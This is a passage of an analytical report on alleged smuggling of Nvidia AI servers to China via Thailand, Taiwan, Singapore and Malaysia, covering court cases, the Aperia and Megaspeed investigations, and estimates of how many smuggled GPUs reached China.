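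In April, English tried to order 500 more servers using another Thai company. He signed another end-user form, but this deal failed too, and prosecutors have not explained why. One likely reason is that he was dealing with the same supplier under his own name after his previous company could not be verified.

According to messages between the three men, Kelly drafted a note to possible partners in March 2024. It said that the group had customers in China, that China was "a banned country for distribution", and that each order could bring millions of dollars in profit. He invited people to find buyers or to act as a "pass through partner". Less than half an hour later, Zheng told him to remove every mention of China. Kelly said he had already told other people much the same. Zheng replied that this was only talk and that nobody could use it against them.

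He was wrong, because prosecutors can charge a conspiracy without showing that any goods moved. Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. The Justice Department then asked the court to hold Zheng without bail. As of the department's announcement, the charges were accusations in criminal complaints, which open a case before a grand jury has considered it. What happened to the $20 million is not public.

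### An unsuitable site in Taiwan

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, announced a case on 24 August 2026 that began outside the United States. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reported that the defendants included senior managers from Taiwanese firms and from the Taiwan branches of international companies. The defendants allegedly sold Supermicro servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to buyers in China. A month earlier, Taiwanese authorities had detained four Supermicro employees for questioning, probably in the same investigation.

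Focus Taiwan reported eight defendants on the day of the indictment, but EconoTimes and Tom's Hardware later reported nine. None of the three outlets explained the difference.

The case concerns 130 servers with B300 chips, which the United States has not offered to license for China even under its looser 2026 policy. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. These accounts include no total price, but at $400,000 per server, the value Malaysian customs put on those in its October seizure, the 130 would be worth about $52 million.

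About two-thirds of the servers that arrived went through Indonesia. A buyer could present a server leaving Taiwan for Indonesia as an ordinary sale. The 16 direct shipments could not be presented that way, so either the defendants relied on some other false statement or nobody questioned those shipments.

The buyer had to be on the maker's whitelist of pre-approved customers and pass an on-site check, which the maker required for orders of eight or more servers. Eight B200 servers, the slightly older model, draw more than 110 kilowatts before cooling, so a visitor can easily recognise a room without the power or cooling for them. All 130 servers would need close to two megawatts.

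Someone did visit the site and found the facility unsuitable. Prosecutors allege that a manager at Nvidia released the order anyway.

If this is true, the check in Taiwan was correct and a manager overrode it, whereas auditors in the Supermicro case in New York allegedly mistook replicas for real servers. But the allegation alone does not prove that the manager knew where the servers would go. Nvidia has argued that young companies often buy hardware before their data centres are ready, and a manager might say the same about an unfinished site. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the manager knew, such as messages or payments.

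The Taiwanese prosecution also covers people whom American courts may struggle to reach, as they have with Steven Chang. Keelung prosecutors can charge people in Taiwan without an extradition treaty.

### How the schemes came apart

| Case | Customer on paper | Goods | What exposed it, or is in evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Janford Realtor, a Florida property company | 400 A100s reached China; agents stopped ten H100 machines and 50 H200s | Two stopped exports; wires from China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
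| ALX, Los Angeles | Customers in Singapore and Japan | More than 200 H100s, and RTX 4090 cards | A customer missing from its address; payments from Hong Kong and China; messages on phones | Probably one guilty plea, with a sentence of a year and a day |
| Lui, Los Angeles | Users in Malaysia and Singapore | Servers worth more than $300 million | Bank records; an email about 27 servers | Arrested in October 2026 |
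| Zheng, Kelly and English | Two companies in Thailand | Orders for 750 and 500 servers; none delivered | The supplier's questions; the chip maker's failed check of the end user | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Keelung | A buyer whose site failed an inspection | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China | Not public | Eight or nine people indicted in August 2026 |

The Zheng case was the only one in which a check by the sellers stopped the hardware from leaving. Both companies checked the buyer before delivery, when refusing meant only losing a sale. English had already paid over $20 million, so the supplier had an incentive to accept his explanation. The supplier was also lucky, since a more careful group would have kept Zheng off the email thread. The chip maker's check in Thailand depended less on luck, because the buyer would have failed it no matter whom English had copied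 in.

A visit to an address also exposed ALX's customer, but it was made by US officials trying to trace a shipment that had arrived according to its papers. By then the GPUs were out of reach. Prosecutors allege that ALX kept exporting until July 2025, well after the 2023 invoice. It is unclear when the officials made their check, so they may not have ignored a warning. Checking the address before the sale would have been far more useful to Supermicro.

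Such a visit does not always help. Janford was a registered company with real owners in Tampa, so a visitor would have found someone to talk to. Asking why the company wanted the goods would have been more useful. The word "Realtor" in its name might have made a seller with no part in the scheme hesitate, which would explain why Ho wanted to add "AI Solutions".

Payments are harder to disguise than destinations because somebody in China eventually has to pay. Prosecutors trace money from China or Hong Kong in the Tampa and ALX cases, as they did with Hao Global. Lui's Malaysian payers made the trail less direct, but prosecutors can now compare their bank records with his export papers. This evidence usually comes late, because a supplier sees only its own customer's payment, which may arrive from an ordinary American account, and not the transfer from China that funded it.

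Private messages can show that a defendant knew where the chips were really going, which shipping papers and bank records cannot. The papers may show a false destination, but a defendant can blame a customer who lied. Prosecutors in the ALX and Zheng cases have messages in which the defendants allegedly discussed China, and in the Lui case they have an email from an alleged partner. In Houston, too, group chats are the main evidence of what the accused men knew.

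No published account credits a customs officer in Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore or Indonesia with discovering any of these five schemes. The first flight carried real servers to the country named on the papers, so an officer there could have opened a carton and found what the sender had declared. The deception concerned the next flight. Malaysia's permit rule, which gave its officers a reason to ask about that flight, began only in July 2025, after nearly all the shipments in the American cases.

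The arrests came late as well. Zheng's deals had collapsed about two years before agents arrested him, and Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024. Investigators need time to obtain foreign records and phone data, and they may delay arrests to identify more people. Any GPUs that reached China could have been in use the whole time. Agents did keep some of the hardware out of China by stopping the last two Tampa exports.

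A court may also exclude prosecutors' evidence. EconoTimes, in its review of five American prosecutions over Nvidia hardware, mentions "one decision excluding key evidence" but does not name the case or say how the decision affected it. That decision is separate from the June 2026 order in Houston, which concerned White House records that the defence wanted to see. Losing the messages would probably hurt prosecutors most in the Zheng case, because no servers ever moved and the alleged crime is what the three men agreed to do. Prosecutors could still point to the missing customer and the payments in the ALX case, and to the seized GPUs in the Tampa case.

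## Where did the servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia go?

Nobody has publicly established where the servers ended up. Since February 2025, Singapore's police have been investigating companies that bought AI servers through Singapore and sent them to Malaysia, but officials can trace the hardware only as far as Malaysia. Prosecutors have charged five people and six companies in a case centred on the Aperia Group, a set of related technology companies. A separate inquiry into Megaspeed, a cloud computing company with an affiliate in Malaysia, has not led to charges.

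### An anonymous tip-off

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations in Singapore, arrested nine people and seized records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day: Alan Wei, the Aperia Group's chief executive; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; and Li Ming, who, according to the police, controlled a different company, Luxuriate Your Life.

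A month earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and very popular AI assistant, and US officials were asking whether it had obtained banned chips through Singapore. Many reports linked the raids to DeepSeek, but K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said they were unconnected. He told reporters on 3 March that the investigation had started with an anonymous tip-off, which had not come from any government. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Shanmugam thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but he did not know how many servers there were.

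He also did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said. Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for records. When a reporter asked about China, he replied that there was some basis for assuming the servers had gone on from Malaysia, but he would not speculate.

Shanmugam suggested at the time that Singapore's agencies might be among the victims, since someone may have misstated the servers' final destination on customs papers. But the fraud charges that followed name the suppliers as the victims.

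### What the buyers allegedly told their suppliers

Prosecutors accuse Wei, Woon and Jenny Lim, the group's chief financial officer, of telling Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese maker Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) dates these statements to between November 2023 and February 2025. Chua's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (2025) describes an earlier charge over a promise to Supermicro that the goods would go only to authorised recipients.

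The prosecution therefore has to show that the officers knew someone else would have the servers, but it does not have to prove who or in which country. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so fraud was the more natural charge. The charge also allowed the case to go ahead while the destination was still unknown.

In November 2023, Li allegedly lied to Supermicro twice, saying that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies, and that he was one of its employees. Police say he controlled the company. They have not explained why he would understate his role, though an employee placing an order attracts fewer questions about a company's ownership than the person who controls it. Li is also charged with helping someone access another company's bank account without permission, and with helping a director of another company neglect his duties.

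Both sets of statements began in the month the United States extended its licence rule to Chinese-headquartered customers abroad, which made a false answer about the end user more useful. Prosecutors have not publicly linked the statements to the rule change.

On 13 March 2025 prosecutors told a court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). About $250 million of this related to Wei and Woon and $140 million to Li, according to Singapore Law Watch. The total was an early estimate of the business under suspicion, not of what reached China. Prosecutors gave it more than a year before they added the charges that name Asus.

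The money laundering charges give some idea of the profit. Police have barred the sale of a house worth S$55 million (about $43 million) that Wei bought in 2024, allegedly with S$38 million from the fraud. Including other sums that prosecutors trace to Wei, Woon and Lim, the alleged proceeds total roughly S$43 million ($33 million). That would be about 13% of the $250 million, a high margin for a company that only passes on other firms' servers. A customer who could not buy directly might pay that much extra, but so might an ordinary customer in a hurry, since GPUs were scarce in 2024.

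Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, their lawyers asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and pointed out that the deals involved suppliers and customers under several countries' rules. Changing rules could explain an incorrectly completed form, but they are a less obvious answer to the accusation that Aperia misled three suppliers over fifteen months about who would use the servers.

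### The resale of 917 servers

Until November 2026, the public charges identified the sellers and the supposed end users, but nobody who had bought servers from Aperia. Prosecutors then charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies in which he held senior posts, Superphi and NJ Global Financial.

CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Superphi faces six charges and NJ Global 35, apparently one for each purchase, and Shi faces all 41 for allegedly consenting to them. Fakti.bg reported that Dell, Asus and Supermicro made the servers, which were worth more than $100 million in total. That is about $110,000 each, less than the value of the servers seized in Malaysia, so some of the 917 may have held fewer GPUs or none. Singapore's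 authorities have not claimed that every server contained Nvidia chips.

These are money laundering charges. Prosecutors treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's fraud and say the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe this. If the court finds that Aperia did not deceive its suppliers, Shi's companies would not have acquired any proceeds of fraud.

The sales also support the original fraud charges, because a company that has resold hundreds of servers will have difficulty claiming to be their end user. But Aperia might have kept running the machines if NJ Global leased them back to it, as finance companies sometimes do with equipment they buy. Police have not said publicly what Superphi and NJ Global did with the servers, or how many of the 917 went to Malaysia.

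CNA dates the charges to 13 November, while The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* dates them to 12 November. At the hearing, the court set bail at S$300,000 and ordered electronic monitoring, over the objection of Shi's lawyer, who said his client was cooperating. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The cases against the other four defendants are pending.

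### Megaspeed's tenant in Malaysia

Megaspeed became widely known in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair, reportedly with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The US Commerce Department had already begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore's police included the company in the inquiry they opened in February 2025.

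Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reported in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The servers never entered the Singapore market. The ministry did not name the Malaysian recipient, but Megaspeed's main presence in Malaysia is Speedmatrix, an affiliate that installs its own servers in rented data centre space.

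The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* reports that The New York Times found more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix in trade records for June 2024 to June 2025. All contained Nvidia technology that needs a licence to go to China, but bringing it into Malaysia was lawful. Each shipment could have been a single board or many pallets, and import records cannot show whether the hardware later left Malaysia. It is also unclear how many shipments came through Singapore.

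Megaspeed looked more like a real operator than OBON, the Bangkok company in the Supermicro case, which reportedly lacked the data-centre space for what it bought. A Malaysian data-centre company set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, enough to run several thousand eight-GPU servers, but had reassigned the capacity to another customer by February 2026. A Megaspeed subsidiary agreed to buy 52 acres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, for a new data centre. It fell behind on the payments and received a default notice in August 2026, but had paid in full by 9 September with money from a source that is not public.

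None of this shows where individual servers went. A company can run thousands of GPUs in Johor and still send others to Shanghai, and its genuine operation there would make its purchases look more plausible.

The latest shipment on record, which The Business Times found, contained Nvidia GPU baseboards and arrived for Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, five months after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. A reseller could have supplied the goods, or they could have been replacement parts or an order placed earlier, but the record does not show which.

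### Inspections that cleared nobody

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in a statement on 23 December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out on-site inspections and reviews over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit chip transfers.

Malaysia's trade ministry objected to the use of its name and said on 13 November 2026 that it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Its officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant as part of routine monitoring of the industry. The ministry warned companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies.

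The American account does not help Megaspeed either. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and BIS agents checked the company in June. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Officials usually take an inquiry further because they have found something, although in this case they may have acted on the records and not on the June check.

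BIS carried out its check on 24 June 2025, with Alice Huang present. Singaporean officers took part, so it was presumably at the company's premises in Singapore. According to Singapore, the servers had gone to Malaysia. Agents in a Singapore office could question the chief executive and read the company's papers, but they could not count servers in Johor. BIS may have visited Malaysian data centres on other dates, but it has not said so. Megaspeed's reference to several inspections might suggest such visits.

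Inspectors who visit the right data centre can count the servers there that day. To learn whether any are missing, they need to match each server to a complete list of deliveries, including those that reached the tenant through resellers.

Megaspeed has promised something closer to this. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls. No result was public by early December. The firm works for Megaspeed and will need the company to give it access, so the inventory's value will depend on whether the firm checks it against suppliers' records and reads the serial numbers from the chips.

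### What Singapore found, and what it could not get

Singapore's statement of 12 November contains the most detailed official findings on Megaspeed, but they are narrow. In February 2026 the police, after consulting the government's lawyers, concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the possibly inaccurate declarations about the servers. That conclusion covers only Huang, and the inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues. None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

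The police did conclude that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at the company. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got back her passport, which officers had taken in June 2025, and left on 26 February 2026. Megaspeed says she had left the company in August 2025.

Singapore's government attributed part of the difficulty in tracing the servers to a lack of help from abroad. Its police needed foreign records to learn whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia, contrary to what companies had declared in Singapore. They sought information from Supermicro, which the government said "provided limited cooperation". Officials raised this with the US authorities in July 2025 and, from September, repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in getting the information. By November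 2026 they had received little.

Supermicro told investors in August 2026 that it was cooperating with the authorities, but it may have meant US authorities. Its lawyers had reason to be careful about what the company gave a foreign police force while US prosecutors were investigating sales of its servers. The US departments' joint statement, issued five days after Singapore's, described the June check as done jointly with Singaporean officers and did not address the complaint. The Star's *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Alice Huang-linked Megaspeed case* (2026) reported that the two governments had by then discussed the case in Washington and agreed to keep talking.

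The two countries had also been investigating separately. Washington opened its inquiry in 2024, but Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the June 2025 check, four months after its own police started investigating the company.

This helps to explain why the Aperia case has reached court and the Megaspeed case has not. A supplier in Singapore can testify about what a customer told it. But if the suspected lie is about where goods went after Malaysia, as in the Megaspeed case, the police need evidence of the actual destination.

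On 23 November 2026, without waiting for a criminal case, BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List, which covers parties that need a licence to receive American goods. The agency cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It did not say that any diversion had taken place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the subsidiary's inclusion a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

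Malaysian officials have been less definite. The home minister said in mid-November that since April 2025 police had been investigating American claims that smugglers used Malaysia as a transit point. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reported that he would not say whether police had found evidence. On 10 November the trade minister had said Malaysia was not investigating Speedmatrix. Three days later his ministry announced its checks with customs.

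### Three countries on one order

An order can be billed to one country, shipped to another and used in a third. In one quarter, Nvidia billed 22% of its sales to customers in Singapore, which made Singapore its largest market after the United States. But on 18 February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that products sold to Singapore and physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

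On those figures, well over 90% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore went somewhere else. That alone is not a sign of smuggling, because large companies often pay for purchases through a regional head office. A company with its regional head office in Singapore may pay from there for servers in Tokyo or Sydney. The 22% therefore does not support the claim that Singapore was taking in a fifth of Nvidia's chips and passing them to China. Tan's 1% does not show where the other chips went.

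Neither figure measures the Aperia trade very well. Nvidia counts the sales it makes itself, and when it sells GPUs to Dell or Supermicro, its customer is the server maker. If Dell then sells a server to a company in Singapore, that is Dell's sale. Megaspeed's suppliers also included server makers. Goods that only pass through an airport on the way to Malaysia do not enter the Singapore market.

Following one server to its last location would require several sets of records:

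| Question | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered and paid? | Order, end-user statement, invoice, bank transfer | The server maker and banks, in the United States, Taiwan, Singapore or elsewhere |
| Where did it first arrive? | Air waybill and customs declaration | The carrier; customs in Singapore and Malaysia |
| Did it leave Malaysia? | Export or transit declaration; since July 2025, a permit | Malaysian customs and trade ministry |
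| Did it enter China? | Import declaration, purchase contract, loan papers | Chinese authorities, companies and banks |
| Where is it running now? | Serial number in the GPU's electronics | The data centre's operator, and sometimes the maker |

No single police force can obtain all of this evidence. Singapore can compel a company in Singapore to hand over its emails but cannot search a warehouse in Johor. American investigators can demand Supermicro's files but need Malaysia's help to get Malaysian customs declarations. China has no reason to help enforce controls aimed at its own companies.

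The gaps are worse for older shipments. The transactions in the Aperia charges ended in February 2025, five months before Malaysia's permit rule began, so investigators can't learn anything from the lack of a permit for servers that left Malaysia before July. Those servers should still have export declarations, but the seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport suggest that a declaration might reveal little if it described the goods as "computer components".

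A buyer may also have had reasons to lie about the end user other than sending the servers to China. Suppliers sometimes refuse to sell to resellers, and Aperia could have been supplying unapproved customers within Malaysia, or a data centre there that rented computing power to Chinese companies. The public evidence does not rule out either explanation.

### The cabinet in Shanghai

The strongest public sign that hardware delivered to Malaysia reached China comes from Bloomberg and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, not from either government's investigation. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a cabinet with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs was at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg's reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, which had built the cabinet, matched the numbers to deliveries it had made to a Malaysian customer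 in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment reached Shanghai and that it should not have been there. The company had shipped the cabinet as a sample unit, with the necessary export permits and the buyer's written promise not to divert it, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Smaller deliveries to the same customer followed. Gigabyte has asked the customer to explain and says it will stop supplies if the customer broke the agreement.

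Gigabyte would not name the customer or say whether Megaspeed was a customer. The cabinet was delivered after Alice Huang had left Megaspeed, by the company's account, and no published report says it passed through Singapore. It therefore doesn't show where the servers in either Singapore inquiry went. Reuters found Chinese central bank records of loans to companies linked to Huang that list up to $270 million of AI computing equipment, much of it at the same data centre. The companies' links to her don't show that Megaspeed bought any of that equipment.

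The documents are also limited as evidence. Borrowers list equipment to support a loan, and a serial number on such a list shows only that somebody claimed to hold the machine. Given the alleged replicas in Thailand, an investigator would want to see the cabinet running to check that it was real. Still, an invented list would be unlikely to include the serial numbers of a cabinet that Gigabyte had really sold to Malaysia, so whoever wrote it probably had the hardware or its papers.

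Gigabyte could identify its customer because it had recorded the serial numbers with the sale. Malaysia's government apparently had no such record. On the day of Gigabyte's announcement, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to tell Malaysia who was buying its chips there and to share its checks on those buyers.

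## How many chips reach China this way?

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand GPUs into China by the end of 2025, counting every route. The most detailed public estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Its central figure is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases firmly support only a small part of that total. Researchers estimate the rest from trade statistics, Chinese sales listings and assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. None of them gives a separate total for Southeast Asia.

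### From dollars to GPUs

Prosecutors and customs officials usually publish the value of a shipment, not the number of GPUs in it, so any count depends on an assumed price. According to the charges against Greg Lui, his 27 H100 servers cost about $281,000 each. Prices inside China are higher. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a Chinese order for servers containing 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $400,000 per eight-GPU server.

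| Servers | Total value | Number | Value per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized at Kuala Lumpur, June 2026 | About $13 million | 72 | About $180,000 |
| Seized at Kuala Lumpur, October 2026 | About $12 million | 30 | About $400,000 |
| Sold by Aperia, 2024 to 2025 | More than $100 million | 917 | At least $109,000 |
| Lui's H100 servers | $7.6 million | 27 | About $281,000 |
| H100 servers ordered by a Chinese buyer | $120 million | 300 | $400,000 |

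The June value looks low for a new eight-GPU H100 server. Hao Global paid Lenovo $180,000 for a baseboard with eight H100s, without a case, memory or network cards. The 72 servers may have held older A100s, or fewer than eight GPUs each. They could also have been H100 servers with an understated price, since customs has not said whether it used the sender's value or its own.

The October value is consistent with either an H100 server at a Chinese black-market price or a newer Blackwell server at an ordinary price. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, which carries a Reuters story, mentions an order of 440 Blackwell systems for $1.52 billion. At almost $3.5 million each, these were probably 72-GPU cabinets, which would make the price about $48,000 per GPU, or $384,000 for eight.

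Aperia's average price could cover a mix of AI servers and ordinary ones. If 300 of the 917 servers were H100 machines at Lui's price and the other 617 were ordinary servers at $25,000, the total would be almost exactly $100 million. Nor is price enough to determine which chips a server contains, since a database server with several terabytes of memory can cost more than $100,000 without a GPU.

Lui's price also narrows the range for the Supermicro case, where the Kuala Lumpur values gave 6,000 to 14,000 servers. If an eight-GPU server cost between $250,000 (a little less than Lui paid) and $400,000 (about the price of a Blackwell machine), the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent would have bought 6,250 to 10,000 servers, with 50,000 to 80,000 GPUs.

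The indictment alleges that "most" of the servers went to China, which would mean at least 25,000 to 40,000 GPUs. The $510 million of servers that allegedly left in the spring of 2025 would have held between 10,000 and 16,000 GPUs.

### What the cases add up to

Court cases could in principle give a minimum number of chips that certainly reached China. The firmest figure is from the Hao Global case. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of Hao Global's GPUs as having reached China.

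Prosecutors also allege specific deliveries to China by the Janford, ALX, Lui, Supermicro and Keelung groups. Together with Hao Global's GPUs, these deliveries total roughly 20,000 to 30,000 GPUs, assuming the same price range. This is a minimum only if the allegations are true.

Epoch AI's own list is much longer, because it includes chips that journalists or officials have reported missing. It contains about 157,000 GPUs for 2024 and 2025. To compare different models, Epoch AI converts the GPUs into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5, and the whole list comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

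About 95% of the GPUs on the list belong to cases with a buyer or a stop in Southeast Asia. That share may partly reflect where American and Singaporean investigators have looked.

Two entries make up most of the total: about 80,000 GPUs from the Supermicro case and 50,000 from Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is the number of chips that an Nvidia audit could not find. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and the auditors found about 86,000 (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. If so, the Megaspeed figure should be close to zero. But Nvidia has not published the warehouse count. It also told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

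The entries for Aperia and Li Ming are even weaker. Epoch AI lists 10,000 GPUs for Aperia and 5,600 for Li Ming, which match $250 million and $140 million of suspect transactions at $25,000 per GPU. Nobody has shown that any of this hardware reached China. Epoch AI therefore treats its total as neither a minimum nor a maximum.

A larger claim appeared in November 2026, when The Information reported that Megaspeed's former chief executive had helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*. That would be more GPUs than on Epoch AI's whole list. The claim relies on people who know her, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The figure may also overlap with Megaspeed's purchases, so adding the two numbers could count some chips twice.

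### What customs statistics can show

In early 2025 many observers took a jump in Malaysia's GPU imports as a sign of smuggling. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which used Taiwanese government data, reported that Malaysia received $6.45 billion of GPUs from January to April, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's exports of complete computers to Malaysia also rose, to $1.87 billion in March, 366% more than a year earlier.

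Malaysia had lawful uses for this hardware. It was building data centres quickly, and buyers were hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule's May deadline. It also has server factories, and GPUs that arrive at them may leave again inside servers for American or European customers. TrendForce reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn assembles server racks in Johor and that a new Supermicro plant there could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. At full output, that plant would have used all $2.74 billion of April's GPUs if it had installed about $550,000 worth in each rack, though nobody has reported that it did.

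Imports into Malaysia are therefore a poor measure of smuggling. A better test compares two countries' records of the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of servers with restricted GPUs, at about $31,000 per GPU, it would represent roughly 100,000 GPUs.

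The difference fits the smuggling methods described in the court cases. A smuggler has to hide the servers from officials in Malaysia, where re-exporting them may be an offence. China does not ban the sale of chips that are under American export controls, so the importer has less reason to lie on arrival.

Mismatches in trade data can also have innocent explanations. Customs authorities often record imports by the country that made the goods, but exports by the next destination. If a factory in Johor sells an ordinary server through a trader in Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. AI servers are also grouped with ordinary ones in the data.

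The comparison also leaves out smuggled hardware that went through Thailand or Indonesia, and any that the importer declared as something other than servers, which probably includes bare baseboards.

### Sellers, tenders and building plans

Other researchers have studied sellers in China, who have to advertise. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings. Together the listings implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

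CNAS calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several traders can advertise the same servers, and a seller can claim stock that does not exist. The count also covers one moment, so it misses GPUs that traders had already sold, and it leaves out any that a company imported for itself.

Sales appear to have grown in 2025. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported sales of more than $1 billion in three months, after Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Traders openly advertised restricted models on social media, and one distributor said, "There's no shortage." Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion paid for about 24,000 GPUs, more than half of them B200s.

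Government purchasing records give much smaller but better-documented counts. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted GPUs for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The GPUs were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, so a search for chip names in the documents will miss many other GPUs.

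C4ADS also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth $13.4 million over three years. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. If that trade is part of the $13.4 million, it accounts for most of the value.

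At the other extreme, Bloomberg in July 2025 counted about 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors in plans for data centres in western China. The plans are good evidence of demand, but they do not show that the chips had arrived. A developer may name Nvidia's best chips to impress local officials or lenders, then buy something else or never finish the building.

### Estimating what nobody caught

To estimate a national total, researchers have to guess how much smuggling leaves no public trace. They use Monte Carlo simulations, in which they assign a range to each unknown, draw values at random many times, and report the spread of the results.

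CNAS modelled two routes for 2024. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and send them on. In the other, a front company runs a real cloud business, buys directly from server makers and diverts some of its order. The median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, gave a median estimate of 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. After the Supermicro indictment became public, that single case raised the median by 30%, to 312,000.

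Epoch AI calculates its figure in two ways and averages them, giving more weight to the method based on known cases. A simplified version of that method shows how much depends on one guess:

1. Count between half and all of the Supermicro purchases, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs. Taking the midpoints reduces the list from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 190,000.
2. Assume that about 80% of the reporting is accurate. That leaves roughly 150,000.
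3. Divide by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. At 25%, Epoch AI's middle value, the total is 600,000. At 80% it is about 190,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million.

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000. Epoch AI based its estimate of the detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

The other method multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of GPUs each might sell. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 GPUs a year. After it added an allowance for GPUs that never pass through these sellers, its median estimate was 700,000. The upper end of this range depends heavily on a few very large sellers that reporters may or may not have found.

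| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
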